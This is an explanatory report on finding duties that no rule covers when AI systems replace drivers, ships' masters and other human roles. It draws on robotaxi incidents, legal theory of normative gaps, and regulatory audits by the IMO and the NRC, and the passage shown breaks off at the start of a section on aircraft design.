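# Methods for finding duties that no rule covers when AI replaces people

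## How a duty disappears when a person is replaced

Laws and safety rules assign many tasks to a person in a role, such as a driver, pilot, ship's master or broker. People in these roles also do many things that no rule mentions. When an AI system takes over the role, its developers work from the written rules and their own idea of the job, and a task that appears in neither can go undone without anyone breaking a rule. An *implicit duty* is a task that others rely on people in a role to do, although no rule spells it out. Lawyers, engineers and accident investigators in aviation, shipping, finance, road transport and nuclear power have developed several methods for finding such duties.

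### A door left open

When a taxi passenger gets out and leaves the door open, the driver shuts it. Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to do this. The car cannot continue its journey until someone closes the door (Min, 2026, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*).

Waymo pays gig workers to close car doors that riders leave open. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes an offer in Atlanta on the delivery app DoorDash of $6.25 for accepting the job and another $5 for completing it. In Los Angeles, workers on Honk, an app for towing and roadside help, reported fees of up to $24 a door, and some spent as long as an hour looking for the car. In a joint statement quoted in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*, Waymo and DoorDash call an open door a "rare event". They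 expect later vehicles to shut their own doors but have given no date.

FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 40. Motor Vehicles and Traffic § 40-6-243* forbids leaving a car door open on the side next to moving traffic for longer than it takes to load or unload passengers. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* has almost identical wording. A passenger who walks away from an open traffic-side door has probably broken the rule, but the rule does not require anyone else to shut the door. Neither provision covers a door on the kerb side, which taxi drivers shut anyway because they want the next fare.

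A *void* is a task that a person used to carry out and that no rule assigns to anyone once that person is gone. Closing the kerb-side door is probably one, although a permit condition or a law against obstructing the street might still apply to a car standing in a lane with its door open.

### Conflicts, unclear rules and plain breaches

US regulations describe in detail what a truck driver must do after stopping on a highway or its shoulder. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices (typically three reflective triangles) at specified points in front of and behind the truck. Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora called placing these devices "not feasible" with no human on board, according to *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), a decision by FMCSA, the US regulator of trucking companies. They wanted to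 mount flashing amber beacons on the cab instead, but another rule requires a truck's outside lamps to burn steadily.

This is a *conflict*, meaning a written rule that an AI system cannot obey, or that forbids its use, because the rule assumes a person. The triangle rule and the open door both become problems because there is no driver, but the law covers only the triangles. It requires someone to set them out when nobody is there to do it. No law requires anyone to close the door, so it stays open until somebody notices the stranded car.

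Another case is an *unclear rule*. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Newsday (2025) reported that the officers let it go, writing that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The doubt was about the *duty-holder*, the person or organisation that the law makes answerable for a duty, and not about what the traffic sign meant. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April 2026 that supply an answer. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, from 1 July 2026 an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

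In other cases, a rule already covers the duty and the machine breaks it. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. Waymo had finished installing a software fix by 17 November, but NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes another Waymo car passing a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. A breach like this can be far more dangerous than an open taxi door, but finding it takes no special method, because the police, the school district and the company already know from Texas law what should have happened.

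### How human work stays out of the text

Some rules assign a duty to a role but leave its content to judgement. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea hold a ship and its crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, which sailors call good seamanship. Nobody has written out these precautions, which come from training, habit and court judgments after collisions. A broad rule of this type is a *general standard*. American pension law has one too, requiring those who manage a retirement plan to act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters. Aviation also leaves room for judgement, by allowing exceptions to its rules. The Law Commission's *Overview* (2024), which summarises a consultation on pilotless flight by the law-reform body for England and Wales, notes that the pilot in command may depart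 from the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

General standards, such as good seamanship, make it hard to find duties that no rule covers. The standard remains in force after the person leaves, so someone checking the rule book finds a rule and moves on. But most of what the standard achieved depended on a trained person who knew what it required on a given night, in given weather. An engineer who has to test a machine for good seamanship needs a list of things to test, which the rule does not provide.

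Other rules assume a body and its senses. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Whether a camera and a microphone count as sight and hearing is a matter of interpretation. If they do not, an uncrewed ship is in conflict with the rule. If they do, the ship complies, but there may still be a void, because a sailor who hears a faint shout also understands that someone may be in the water, and the people who drafted the rule had no reason to require that understanding separately from hearing.

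Sometimes an assumption is so basic that no one writes a rule about it. The Law Commission observes that the law does not address whether one remote pilot may fly several passenger aircraft at once, because until now nobody could. A pilot on board can fly only one aircraft at a time, so no legal limit was needed. The Commission asks whether there should be one now.

No rule, broad or narrow, covers the last group of duties, because people carry them out anyway. They notice that something is wrong, and they warn, refuse or tell someone. A bank clerk may delay a transfer because the customer at the counter looks frightened, whether or not any instruction covers it.

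Robotaxis are a well-documented case. When a passenger falls asleep in an ordinary taxi, the driver shouts or shakes them awake at the end of the ride. In a driverless car, a remote assistant speaks to the passenger through the speakers and watches through the interior camera. If the passenger does not stir, company protocols often require a call to emergency services. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports 99 such calls in Austin during Waymo's first nine months there. When the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Ambulance crews and firefighters now have to tell sleep from collapse, a task that took a driver a few seconds.

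Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes earlier cases of the problem, which San Francisco officials reported in a letter to the state regulator. The letter listed three emergency calls within a couple of months, all about unresponsive riders in the cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The care of riders in California is at least partly in writing, since Waymo asked the state regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

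Moving the car is another such task. A taxi driver who blocks a fire engine can usually move when a firefighter shouts. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, TTNews reports, other people had to move more than 60 stalled Waymo cars, some of which were blocking emergency crews. Regulators have begun to write the missing duty down. Covington explains that under California's new rules, a manufacturer's plan for emergency crews must tell them how to get the vehicle off the road, but this helps only crews that know the plan. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, told the reporters that firefighters with four minutes to reach a scene will not look up which company's car is in front of them, and asked for one standard procedure.

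How soon anyone deals with a void seems to depend on who pays for it. A Waymo car can't earn money while its door is open, so the company found people to shut the door without waiting for a regulator. But the city bears most of the cost when a rider falls asleep. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in the same article, argues that companies lose much of their incentive to act when somebody else can take on the responsibility.

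### Why the search usually starts with conflicts

When a rule conflicts with automation, the company it blocks can go to court. Aurora sued after the trucking regulator, FMCSA, refused a request in December 2024 to use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles, and by October 2025 it had a temporary waiver, as CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks* recounts. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora said it had 109 heavy trucks and expected its fleet to grow into the thousands, which explains why it kept seeking relief. The agency granted the five-year exemption in October 2026 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons*). Robotaxi makers use the same kind of procedure. Reason's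 *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) covers the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, which went to Amazon's subsidiary Zoox.

An applicant to the trucking regulator must name the provisions from which it wants an exemption, so it cannot apply for relief from a duty that was never written down. A government that learns about automation mainly through such applications will therefore hear a lot about rules that conflict with automation and very little about duties that no rule covers.

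Official reviews can look more widely. The Law Commission set out to find gaps, uncertainties and provisions that could prevent safe deployment, which roughly match voids, unclear rules and conflicts. The International Maritime Organization has also reviewed its treaties for autonomous ships, which it calls MASS. Even so, a reviewer working from a rule book begins with its provisions. The reviewer can see a conflict in the text, but to spot a void, they have to know something about the job that the text leaves out.

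The dispute over warning triangles shows how a conflict with an existing rule can obscure a duty that no rule covers. The regulator had to decide whether beacons would warn other motorists at least as well as triangles do. It rejected the first application because the companies described the beacons too vaguely and sought an exemption for every autonomous truck operator in the country. Later evidence was encouraging but limited. In the first three months of the waiver, 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles with no collisions involving a stopped truck using its beacons, but the beacons were lit for just under ten hours in total.

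All of this concerns one function, warning traffic. A driver who gets out to place a triangle also walks the length of the trailer, and may see a smouldering tyre or a load about to shift. Applicants for an exemption from the triangle rule have no reason to mention this. A transit workers' union came closer to identifying what would be lost, in one of the 51 public comments that FMCSA received on the first application. It objected that there was no data on how the beacons would perform on a truck lying on its side, or in a fire. A human driver would improvise in those situations, perhaps by running back up the road and waving.

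### The coverage table

A simple device for making voids visible is the *coverage table*, which sets each function beside the rule that requires it and the duty-holder. An empty cell marks a possible void. Three of the cases above look like this, with a dash for an empty cell:

| Function | Rule that requires it | Duty-holder with no driver aboard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut a kerb-side door that a passenger left open | — | — | Possible void; Waymo pays people to do it by choice |
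| Warn traffic about a stopped truck | Federal rule on flashers and warning devices | The trucking company, using beacons under the exemption | Conflict, settled for five years |
| Obey a no-U-turn sign | State traffic law | Unclear in 2025; in California since July 2026, the manufacturer must answer a police notice | Unclear rule, since clarified |

A row for the sleeping passenger would take more judgement to fill in, because the operators do have protocols. But a company can rewrite its own protocol at any time, and the law may hold nobody answerable if it does. It is safer to leave the rule cell empty and record the protocol in the last column, as the table does with the payments for doors.

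A bigger difficulty is that the table can expose a missing rule only for a function that someone has thought to list in the first column. If nobody had thought about doors, the table would have no row for them, and so no dash to mark the missing rule.

Much of the work of finding voids is therefore filling in that column. Legal theorists offer stricter definitions of a gap, which help decide what counts as an empty cell. Text audits examine existing rules one provision at a time, while functional decomposition starts from the tasks a flight or voyage requires, regardless of who does them. Lawyers have compiled inventories of the duties that fall on a pilot or driver. Experimenters remove the person and observe what changes, and incident records provide similar evidence for systems already in service. In adversarial exercises, a team looks for ways harm could occur even when everyone obeys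 every written rule.

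## What legal theory says a gap is

Telling whether a cell in a coverage table is really empty is an old problem in legal philosophy. The most exact answer comes from *Normative Systems* (1971), in which the Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin treat a set of rules much as a logician treats a set of axioms and ask which situations the rules settle.

### Cases and solutions

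The analyst starts with one action, such as returning a piece of land, and lists the properties that might affect whether someone has to perform it. Each property is either present or absent, so *n* properties give 2ⁿ combinations, called *elementary cases*. The analyst then writes down the solution the rules give for each case (obligatory, forbidden or optional). A *normative gap* is a case for which the rules give no solution.

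The book's example comes from the old Argentine Civil Code. Someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third party, and the owner wants it back. Three properties matter, which gives eight possible cases: whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether the present holder did, and whether the holder gave something in return. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro 2018) recounts that lawyers thought the holder had to return the land in seven of these cases. The two relevant articles gave no answer for the eighth, in which both parties acted in good faith and the holder had paid. Two well-known Argentine lawyers disagreed about that case. Allende thought the holder could keep the land, and Molinario thought the holder had to return it.

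Alchourrón and Bulygin claimed only that those two articles were incomplete, since another part of the Code might have contained the answer. In their sense, a gap is relative to a chosen set of rules, so anyone who reports one should say which rules they read.

Other cases have a solution, but it ignores a property that ought to matter. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an *axiological gap*. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, retells their example, a German case from 1927. A doctor performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion without distinguishing such cases. The court acquitted the doctor on the ground that the code had a gap. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's view, the code gave a clear answer that the judges found unjust.

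A rule can be bad without having a gap of this kind. Lawmakers may have considered every relevant property and still chosen a poor solution. Calling something a gap suggests that they overlooked a property and would have decided differently had they considered it. Rodríguez warns that this is hard to prove, and that jurists sometimes pass off their own values as the lawmaker's intention. But sometimes the oversight is plain. A law of Bologna punished anyone who shed blood in the streets, and the jurist Samuel Pufendorf read it as not applying to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. Rules about drivers and ships' masters often have a similar oversight, because their drafters had no reason to imagine a vehicle without a driver or a ship without a master.

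*Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) distinguishes two other difficulties that arise when someone applies a rule to a particular event. In a *gap of knowledge*, people lack the facts they need to tell whether the rule applies. In a *gap of recognition*, a concept in the rule is too vague to settle whether it applies. Whether a microphone counts as "hearing" under the collision regulations is a gap of recognition. A remote operator who cannot tell from a video feed whether the people in a drifting boat need help has a gap of knowledge. A sailor alongside might have been able to tell, and a better camera may let the operator do so too.

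### A person in the water

The duty to help people in distress at sea shows how these definitions work when a person leaves a role. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges every state to require the master of a ship flying its flag to assist anyone found at sea "in danger of being lost". The master need not do so at serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers. With "person in distress" and "master on board" as the properties, there are four cases:

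| Case | Person in distress | Master on board | Solution under article 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Duty to assist, unless this would cause serious danger |
| 2 | Yes | No | — |
| 3 | No | Yes | — |
| 4 | No | No | — |

By the strict definition, three of the four cells are empty, but only case 2 looks like a problem, because nobody needs help in cases 3 and 4.

Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish a gap from a matter that the law leaves alone. Soeteman, a legal philosopher whom Navarro quotes, calls it "a question of valuation". Navarro replies that only the lawmakers' valuations count, so a gap can arise only among circumstances that they chose to regulate. By that test, a taxi door left open on the kerb side is unregulated but not a gap. The search for voids uses the more factual test of whether a person in the role used to carry out the task. Case 2 passes this test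 because masters of crewed ships did rescue people.

Whether the cell in case 2 is empty depends on what "master" means. If it means a person on the ship, a crewless ship has no master, and its flag state has nobody to impose the duty on. A wider reading would include a person in charge on shore, a role that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) addresses in its 2026 code for autonomous ships. Heidar, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, stresses that the duty applies to all vessels in all areas of the sea, which gives the wider reading some support.

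On the wider reading, the remote master has the duty, but nobody is aboard to throw a line or haul survivors in. Article 98 gives the same solution whether or not anyone is on deck, although their presence ought to make a difference. The wider reading therefore replaces the normative gap with an axiological one. Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, makes the general point that we must interpret a rule before we can tell the two kinds of gap apart.

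An exception in the article makes this second gap worse. A master who learns of people in distress must go to their rescue only as far as such action "may reasonably be expected". Halog reports in *(No) Help in Sight?* that some writers use the exception to argue for a lower standard, because nobody can reasonably expect a rescue from a ship with no crew aboard. On that view, an owner could build a ship with no ladder, shelter or drinking water, and a remote master who saw survivors drift past could comply fully just by radioing the coastguard.

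Halog rejects this view. Halog argues that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare for rescue, since the rule would otherwise have no effect, and that a flag state that demands no preparation fails to meet its own obligation. An uncrewed ship could have equipment for people to climb aboard and a space with food, water and basic medical supplies, and it could take them to shore. The only thing it could not provide is care by trained medical staff. A draft of the IMO's code similarly called for rescue equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors, and a way for them to talk to the remote operation centre.

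Another treaty, the SOLAS convention on safety at sea, already requires each ship to have its own plan for recovering people from the water, so looking only at article 98 would overstate the gap. But Halog still has to rely on interpretation to require what a crew would have done anyway, and the draft code left the choice of rescue capabilities to each flag state.

### Whether the law can have gaps at all

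Some legal theorists deny that normative gaps exist. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that the law permits whatever it does not forbid. On this view, if no rule obliges the owner of a crewless ship to stop for a raft, the owner may sail on. A court that dismisses a claim by the survivors' families then applies existing law rather than filling a gap. Navarro explains that Kelsen thought judges who speak of gaps use a fiction to avoid a result that the law already provides.

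Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law at Oxford, gave the argument a logical form. Raz accepted that the law can be indeterminate where its concepts are imprecise or its reasons conflict. He denied that it can be indeterminate where it is silent. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, sets out the steps:

1. Let LRp mean "the law gives a conclusive reason to do p", and let L¬Rp mean "according to the law, there is no conclusive reason to do p".
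2. A genuine gap would be a case in which both are false: ¬(LRp ∨ L¬Rp).
3. Raz holds that the two ways of denying a reason are equivalent: ¬LRp ↔ L¬Rp.
4. Substituting one for the other turns the gap into ¬(LRp ∨ ¬LRp), which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on its third step, which Navarro objects rules out gaps by definition. On one reading, the step means only that an action is not prohibited if and only if it is not prohibited, and no judge can settle a dispute with a tautology. Raz also believed that judges must dismiss claims that no law supports. Navarro answers that this would be a legal duty like any other, and some authority would have to have created it.

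Rodríguez, following Alchourrón and Bulygin, traces the problem with Kelsen's principle, that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted, to two senses of "permitted". An action is weakly permitted when no rule forbids it and strongly permitted when a rule allows it. In the weak sense, the principle is trivially true, but an action can be weakly permitted even where the law has a gap. In the strong sense, the principle would close every gap, but it holds only in a legal system with a rule to that effect, such as one that makes it unlawful to interfere with anything the law does not prohibit.

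The reply seems right, but even if Kelsen were correct, little would change for finding voids. He was explaining how a court can decide a case, while a void depends on whether anyone does the task. If the owner of the ship may lawfully sail past the raft, that permission is the problem, and writing "permitted" in the empty cell does not rescue anyone.

### Negligence and other general standards

A stronger and more practical objection is that even if no specific rule covers the raft, the law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, and courts can apply it to any machine. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, argues that the common law's general-purpose tools are the most powerful for governing technical change and are "already on the books". It also argues that legislation passed in alarm at a new invention entrenches established firms, suppresses experiment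 and replaces old principles with "bespoke but brittle rules".

General standards do grow to cover new things. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that where the law requires what is reasonably practicable, or what a competent professional would do, using a cheap tool that outperforms people can go from optional to obligatory. For example, courts in the United States, England and Ireland have approved software that helps lawyers review documents, and the Supreme Court of the Australian state of Victoria now expects lawyers to use such software for large reviews.

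So a general standard can impose a duty that nobody had written down, but a court usually decides what reasonable care required only after someone has been harmed and has sued. An engineer designing a ship's rescue equipment needs to know years earlier. Negligence law is also weak on omissions. Common-law courts rarely hold a bystander liable for failing to help a stranger, and many implicit duties are duties to give that kind of help.

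Raz's own theory raises another problem for the objection. He held that standards that appeal to moral considerations create gaps, because a judge who applies one has discretion. *Raz on Gaps* calls this the surprising part of the theory, because English law refuses to enforce some immoral contracts, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. Raz's claim looks too strong for everyday contracts, but it is more plausible for a crewless ship, where few decided cases show what reasonable care means.

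A general standard also needs a duty-holder. Blycha and colleagues describe two ways the law can fail to find one for an AI agent. A company may be easy to identify but deny responsibility for conduct that it neither directed nor foresaw. Or there may be nobody to identify, because whoever deployed the agent has died, dissolved or stayed anonymous. They also cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who sees a perverse incentive in the law of agency. If liability depends on how much control an operator exercises, the operator can reduce its liability by exercising less control.

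Blycha and colleagues use these problems to promote their own registry for AI agents, and they overstate the first one. Elsewhere they argue that published incidents have already made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company could not easily claim that it was surprised. The missing owner is the harder problem. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, leaving no person to hold responsible when it causes harm.

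Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law, which lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come to court, the court can have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim. They suggest that courts might similarly seize the operating funds of an ownerless AI. The injured person could then collect money, but the seizure would not assign the task to anyone who could carry it out.

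### What technical change does to existing rules

Theories of gaps describe the law at one moment. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) examines what happens when technology changes, and sorts the resulting legal problems into four types. First, a new technology sometimes needs a law of its own, as the railways did. Second, it may be unclear how existing law applies to new conduct. Third, a rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters did not have the technology in mind. Fourth, a rule may become obsolete because the premise that justified it no longer holds.

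Most of the problems with driverless vehicles and crewless ships fit this scheme. The San Bruno police faced uncertainty because they did not know whom to ticket. The rule that a truck's outside lamps must burn steadily was too broad because it ruled out flashing beacons. A rescue duty is too narrow if it applies only to a master on board, since a crewless ship has no one in that role.

Voids fit these types less well, because Bennett Moses is concerned with technology that makes new conduct possible, such as rail travel or in vitro fertilisation, while a void arises when old conduct stops. No rule covered kerb-side taxi doors, so none could become uncertain or obsolete. The door fits the first type, the need for a new law, but only once somebody has noticed the need.

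A review reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation used an adapted version of the scheme to sort fifty gaps in American regulation that AI has caused or may cause. Only 12% were new problems that called for new or adapted regulation. In another 20%, AI had made or would make rules obsolete, and a quarter involved badly targeted rules. That leaves a little over two fifths for uncertainty. But the reviewer collected the gaps from academic literature, so the sample contains only problems scholars had already noticed. The small share of new problems is therefore weak evidence that voids are rare.

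To remedy gaps, Bennett Moses trusts agencies, courts and law-reform bodies that can keep adjusting the rules more than she trusts rules that mention no particular technology. She thinks such wording can treat existing technologies fairly but will not keep working as technology changes.

In more recent work, Blycha and colleagues point out that many professional statutes place a duty on a registered human being, and that a firm can provide the service only through that person. Examples include financial advice, auditing, engineering and the health professions. An AI system that gives the advice is neither the registered person nor the firm. The law attributes the system's work afterwards, if at all, to the registered person responsible for it. In the terms of the table above, "registered person involved" is the same kind of condition as "master on board", and when it is not met the cell may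 be empty.

Blycha and colleagues would amend these statutes to tie each AI system to a registered individual who answers for it, and to extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to the system's work. That would fill the empty cell. The individual could still be in the remote master's position, responsible for work that one person cannot follow closely. Blycha and colleagues recognise this danger and hope to reduce it by having the individual set limits on the system in advance and decide the cases it refers back.

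### Properties that nobody listed

The method of elementary cases is thorough once someone has listed the properties. If the analyst adds "someone aboard can haul survivors in" to the distress example, the four cases become eight, and the remote master with an empty deck gets a separate row. Each further property doubles the table, so ten properties give 1,024 cases and twenty give more than a million.

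A computer can work through a million rows, so the size of the table is a smaller problem than finding the properties. Somebody has to think of those first, as with the functions in a coverage table, because logic cannot supply them. The same is true of actions. Navarro notes that a set of rules that is complete for one action is always incomplete for some other. A finished table about rescuing people would therefore not show that nobody reports drifting containers any more.

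Both lists have to come from knowledge of the work, which engineers try to capture by breaking a role into functions. Even a careful list can miss something. A ladder that needs no crew may satisfy the draft code's call for rescue equipment that works without a crew, and it will save a survivor who can climb. But any sailor on deck would see that someone too cold to grip the rungs has to be lifted. An analyst who knows nothing about cold water is unlikely to add the survivor's ability to climb as a fourth property, which brings the number of cases to sixteen.

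## Audits of existing rule texts

In a *text audit*, auditors review existing rules to see how they apply when a machine takes over a person's role. They first choose which texts to read and decide what to assume about the machine and any people who remain. For each provision, they record whether the machine could comply and suggest a remedy if it could not. They then look for problems that recur across many provisions.

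Existing rules give auditors a starting list of functions that somebody once considered worth regulating. Large audits of shipping treaties, nuclear guidance and aircraft design rules found mostly conflicts and unclear rules, as one would expect from reading a rule book, but each also found a few possible voids.

### Shipping treaties

The International Maritime Organization carried out a regulatory scoping exercise between 2018 and 2021. Its Maritime Safety Committee reviewed the safety treaties, including SOLAS, the collision regulations and the convention on seafarers' training. Governments volunteered to read particular treaties, and other governments commented on the results.

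The IMO first defined four degrees of autonomy so that the reviewers would know what kind of ship to imagine. At degree one, a crew runs the ship with help from automated systems. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, people elsewhere control it and no seafarers are on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and acts on them by itself.

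For each degree, the reviewers gave every provision a letter. The examples in the last column illustrate the case of a ship with no crew and are not IMO findings.

| Letter | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applies to autonomous ships and prevents their operation | A task that a seafarer must do by hand on board |
| B | Applies, does not prevent operation and needs no action | A standard for the strength of the hull |
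| C | Applies and does not prevent operation, but may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps | A proper lookout "by sight and hearing" |
| D | Does not apply to autonomous ships | Training for seafarers who serve on board |

The lookout rule's letter depends on the degree of autonomy. With a full crew, it would be B. Without one, it would be C if the reviewer accepts a camera and a microphone as sight and hearing, because someone would still need to confirm that reading. If the reviewer doesn't accept them, it would be A.

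In a second step, the reviewers considered how best to deal with each treaty at each degree. The options were to (I) rely on equivalent arrangements the treaty already allows or on a new interpretation, (II) amend the treaty, (III) write a new one, or (IV) do none of these.

IMO reviewers could record a gap under C, which includes provisions that "may contain gaps", but they had to notice it while reading a provision about something else. Gaps are easiest to miss under D. The training convention covers seafarers serving on board, so it has nothing to apply to on a ship without any, and it doesn't prevent the ship from operating. Yet the convention is one reason ships have people on board who have practised putting out a fire and launching a boat. If a reviewer marks it D and moves on, nobody asks who will do those things instead.

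The exercise also depended on its assumptions about the ship. The reviewers considered each degree separately, although the IMO recognised that a ship might operate at more than one degree during one voyage. For example, a crew might take a ship out of harbour and then hand control to operators on shore. Someone would have to make sure that those operators had control before the last sailor left, but a reviewer who considers one degree at a time has little reason to think about the handover. The definition of degree four also leaves open whether anyone is on board, which greatly affects how a rule about lifeboats would apply.

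The committee identified eleven common gaps and themes. Three are about who is in charge: what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean, whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer, and what a remote control station must be able to do. Four are about work on board: manual operations and alarms on the bridge, personnel tasks such as firefighting and maintenance, watchkeeping, and search and rescue. The other four are terminology, the certificates and manuals a ship must carry, the information it needs on board to operate safely, and connectivity and cybersecurity.

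Most of these are conflicts or unclear rules. Search and rescue is an exception, since a crewless ship could obey every rule about its own safety and still be unable to help people in a raft. Bridge alarms also involve a duty that the treaties do not spell out. An alarm on an empty bridge satisfies a rule that requires an alarm there, but the rule used to work because an officer would hear the alarm, understand it and act. A reviewer can find this implicit duty by asking who will hear the alarm now.

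General standards caused more trouble. Marine Link, a shipping news site, reports that the IMO expected autonomous ships to cause "distortion or a lack of clarity" in the collision regulations. The regulations do not define good seamanship, "risk of collision" or "safe distance", and a programmer needs a measurable definition of each. An audit can list such terms but cannot define them.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships came afterwards. It is non-mandatory, and the IMO was due to finalise it in 2026, according to *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a consistency review published online by IACS, the association of ship classification societies. The review's submitters include Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

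### Nuclear guidance and implied manual actions

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, began a similar assessment in June 2023 and published the resulting report in October 2024. The Southwest Research Institute did the reading. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes how its researchers started with the agency's regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways of meeting the regulations and are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. There are more than 500 of them. The researchers asked three questions:

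1. Can someone use AI within the scope of the guide?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
3. Does the guide give adequate guidance for evaluating the AI?

The audit found potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven, and then checked the regulations for conflicts on the same points. The gaps fall into eight categories. Guides on special computations and on safety software may not explain well enough how to judge a machine-learning model. Guides on testing a plant before it starts up may leave out tests that AI would need. Some guides on radiation safety imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks. Guides on training do not make clear whether operators must still learn to use controls that an AI system has taken over. The remaining categories are implied manual actions, periodic testing and monitoring, and the conditions that make a control room habitable.

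The institute's category of *implied manual actions* comes closest to implicit duties. It covers wording that assumes an operator or technician will do something, even though the guide may never say a human must. The category for periodic testing, monitoring and reporting contains similar assumptions about routine checks, and more guides fall into it than into any other.

The researchers noted these passages because an AI system might do the task in a way that clashes with the wording. The same passages could also help find duties that no rule covers. Suppose a guide is written for a technician who visits a pump every month to test it. A sensor could run the test and meet the guide's requirements. But the technician might also have noticed a puddle under the next pump or a fire door wedged open. The guide covers neither, but it shows where a person used to go and how often. An engineer could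 take it to someone who has done the rounds and ask what else they look at.

The institute also found that most regulations require an action without specifying who performs it. This lets developers hand the action to a machine without asking for a new rule. It also makes voids harder to find, because the text of such a rule doesn't show what the person performing the action added.

The habitability category has a better example of a possible void than anything under manual actions. Some guides describe how to keep a control room's air clean and its radiation low enough for the people working there. These measures generally protect critical equipment too. If a plant ran without operators in the room, its owner could reasonably argue that the guidance on breathable air no longer applied, and the equipment might then lose its protection. The researchers could see this problem because the text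 described the room in detail. The institute suggested refocusing the guidance on the equipment.

The NRC calls its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance may help. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, calling the regulations "fairly flexible". Staff presented the findings at a September 2024 workshop with about 430 participants from 12 countries. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that companies there asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which they and the agency could work together on safety-related uses.

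A working group then considered nine options for dealing with the 71 guides, and Dennis (2025) reported its conclusions that September in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group found four options least attractive: revising the guides one by one, relying on outside standards, changing nothing, and starting new rulemaking. It preferred the other five, all kinds of guidance document, which ranged from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. It recommended that each part of the agency choose the kind that suited its work, beginning with topics such as online monitoring and cybersecurity.

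The group's choice makes sense for conflicts and unclear rules, because one general guide can cover how everyone should test an AI system. It helps less with implied manual actions, which differ from one guide to the next. The institute's six recommendations have the same emphasis. Four call for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and checking computations. The other two are to study what other federal agencies have done and to run a pilot programme. None involves asking operators what they do beyond their instructions.

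The text the institute audited may not last long. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* explains that a presidential order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations and issue final rules and guidance by November 2026. A wholesale rewrite could remove many of the phrases that showed the auditors where a person does the work, which would leave the audit out of date.

### Aircraft design and safety intent

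Part 23 of the US aviation regulations sets design standards for light aeroplanes. Its drafters generally assumed a pilot on board, so the words "pilot" and "flightcrew" appear in many of its paragraphs. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an uncrewed aircraft could comply with those paragraphs. The standards organisation ASTM International published it as a white paper in May 2025. Seven of its nine contributors worked for aerospace companies, including Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Joby Aviation. The others were a NASA employee and a consultant who advised a trade association for uncrewed vehicles.

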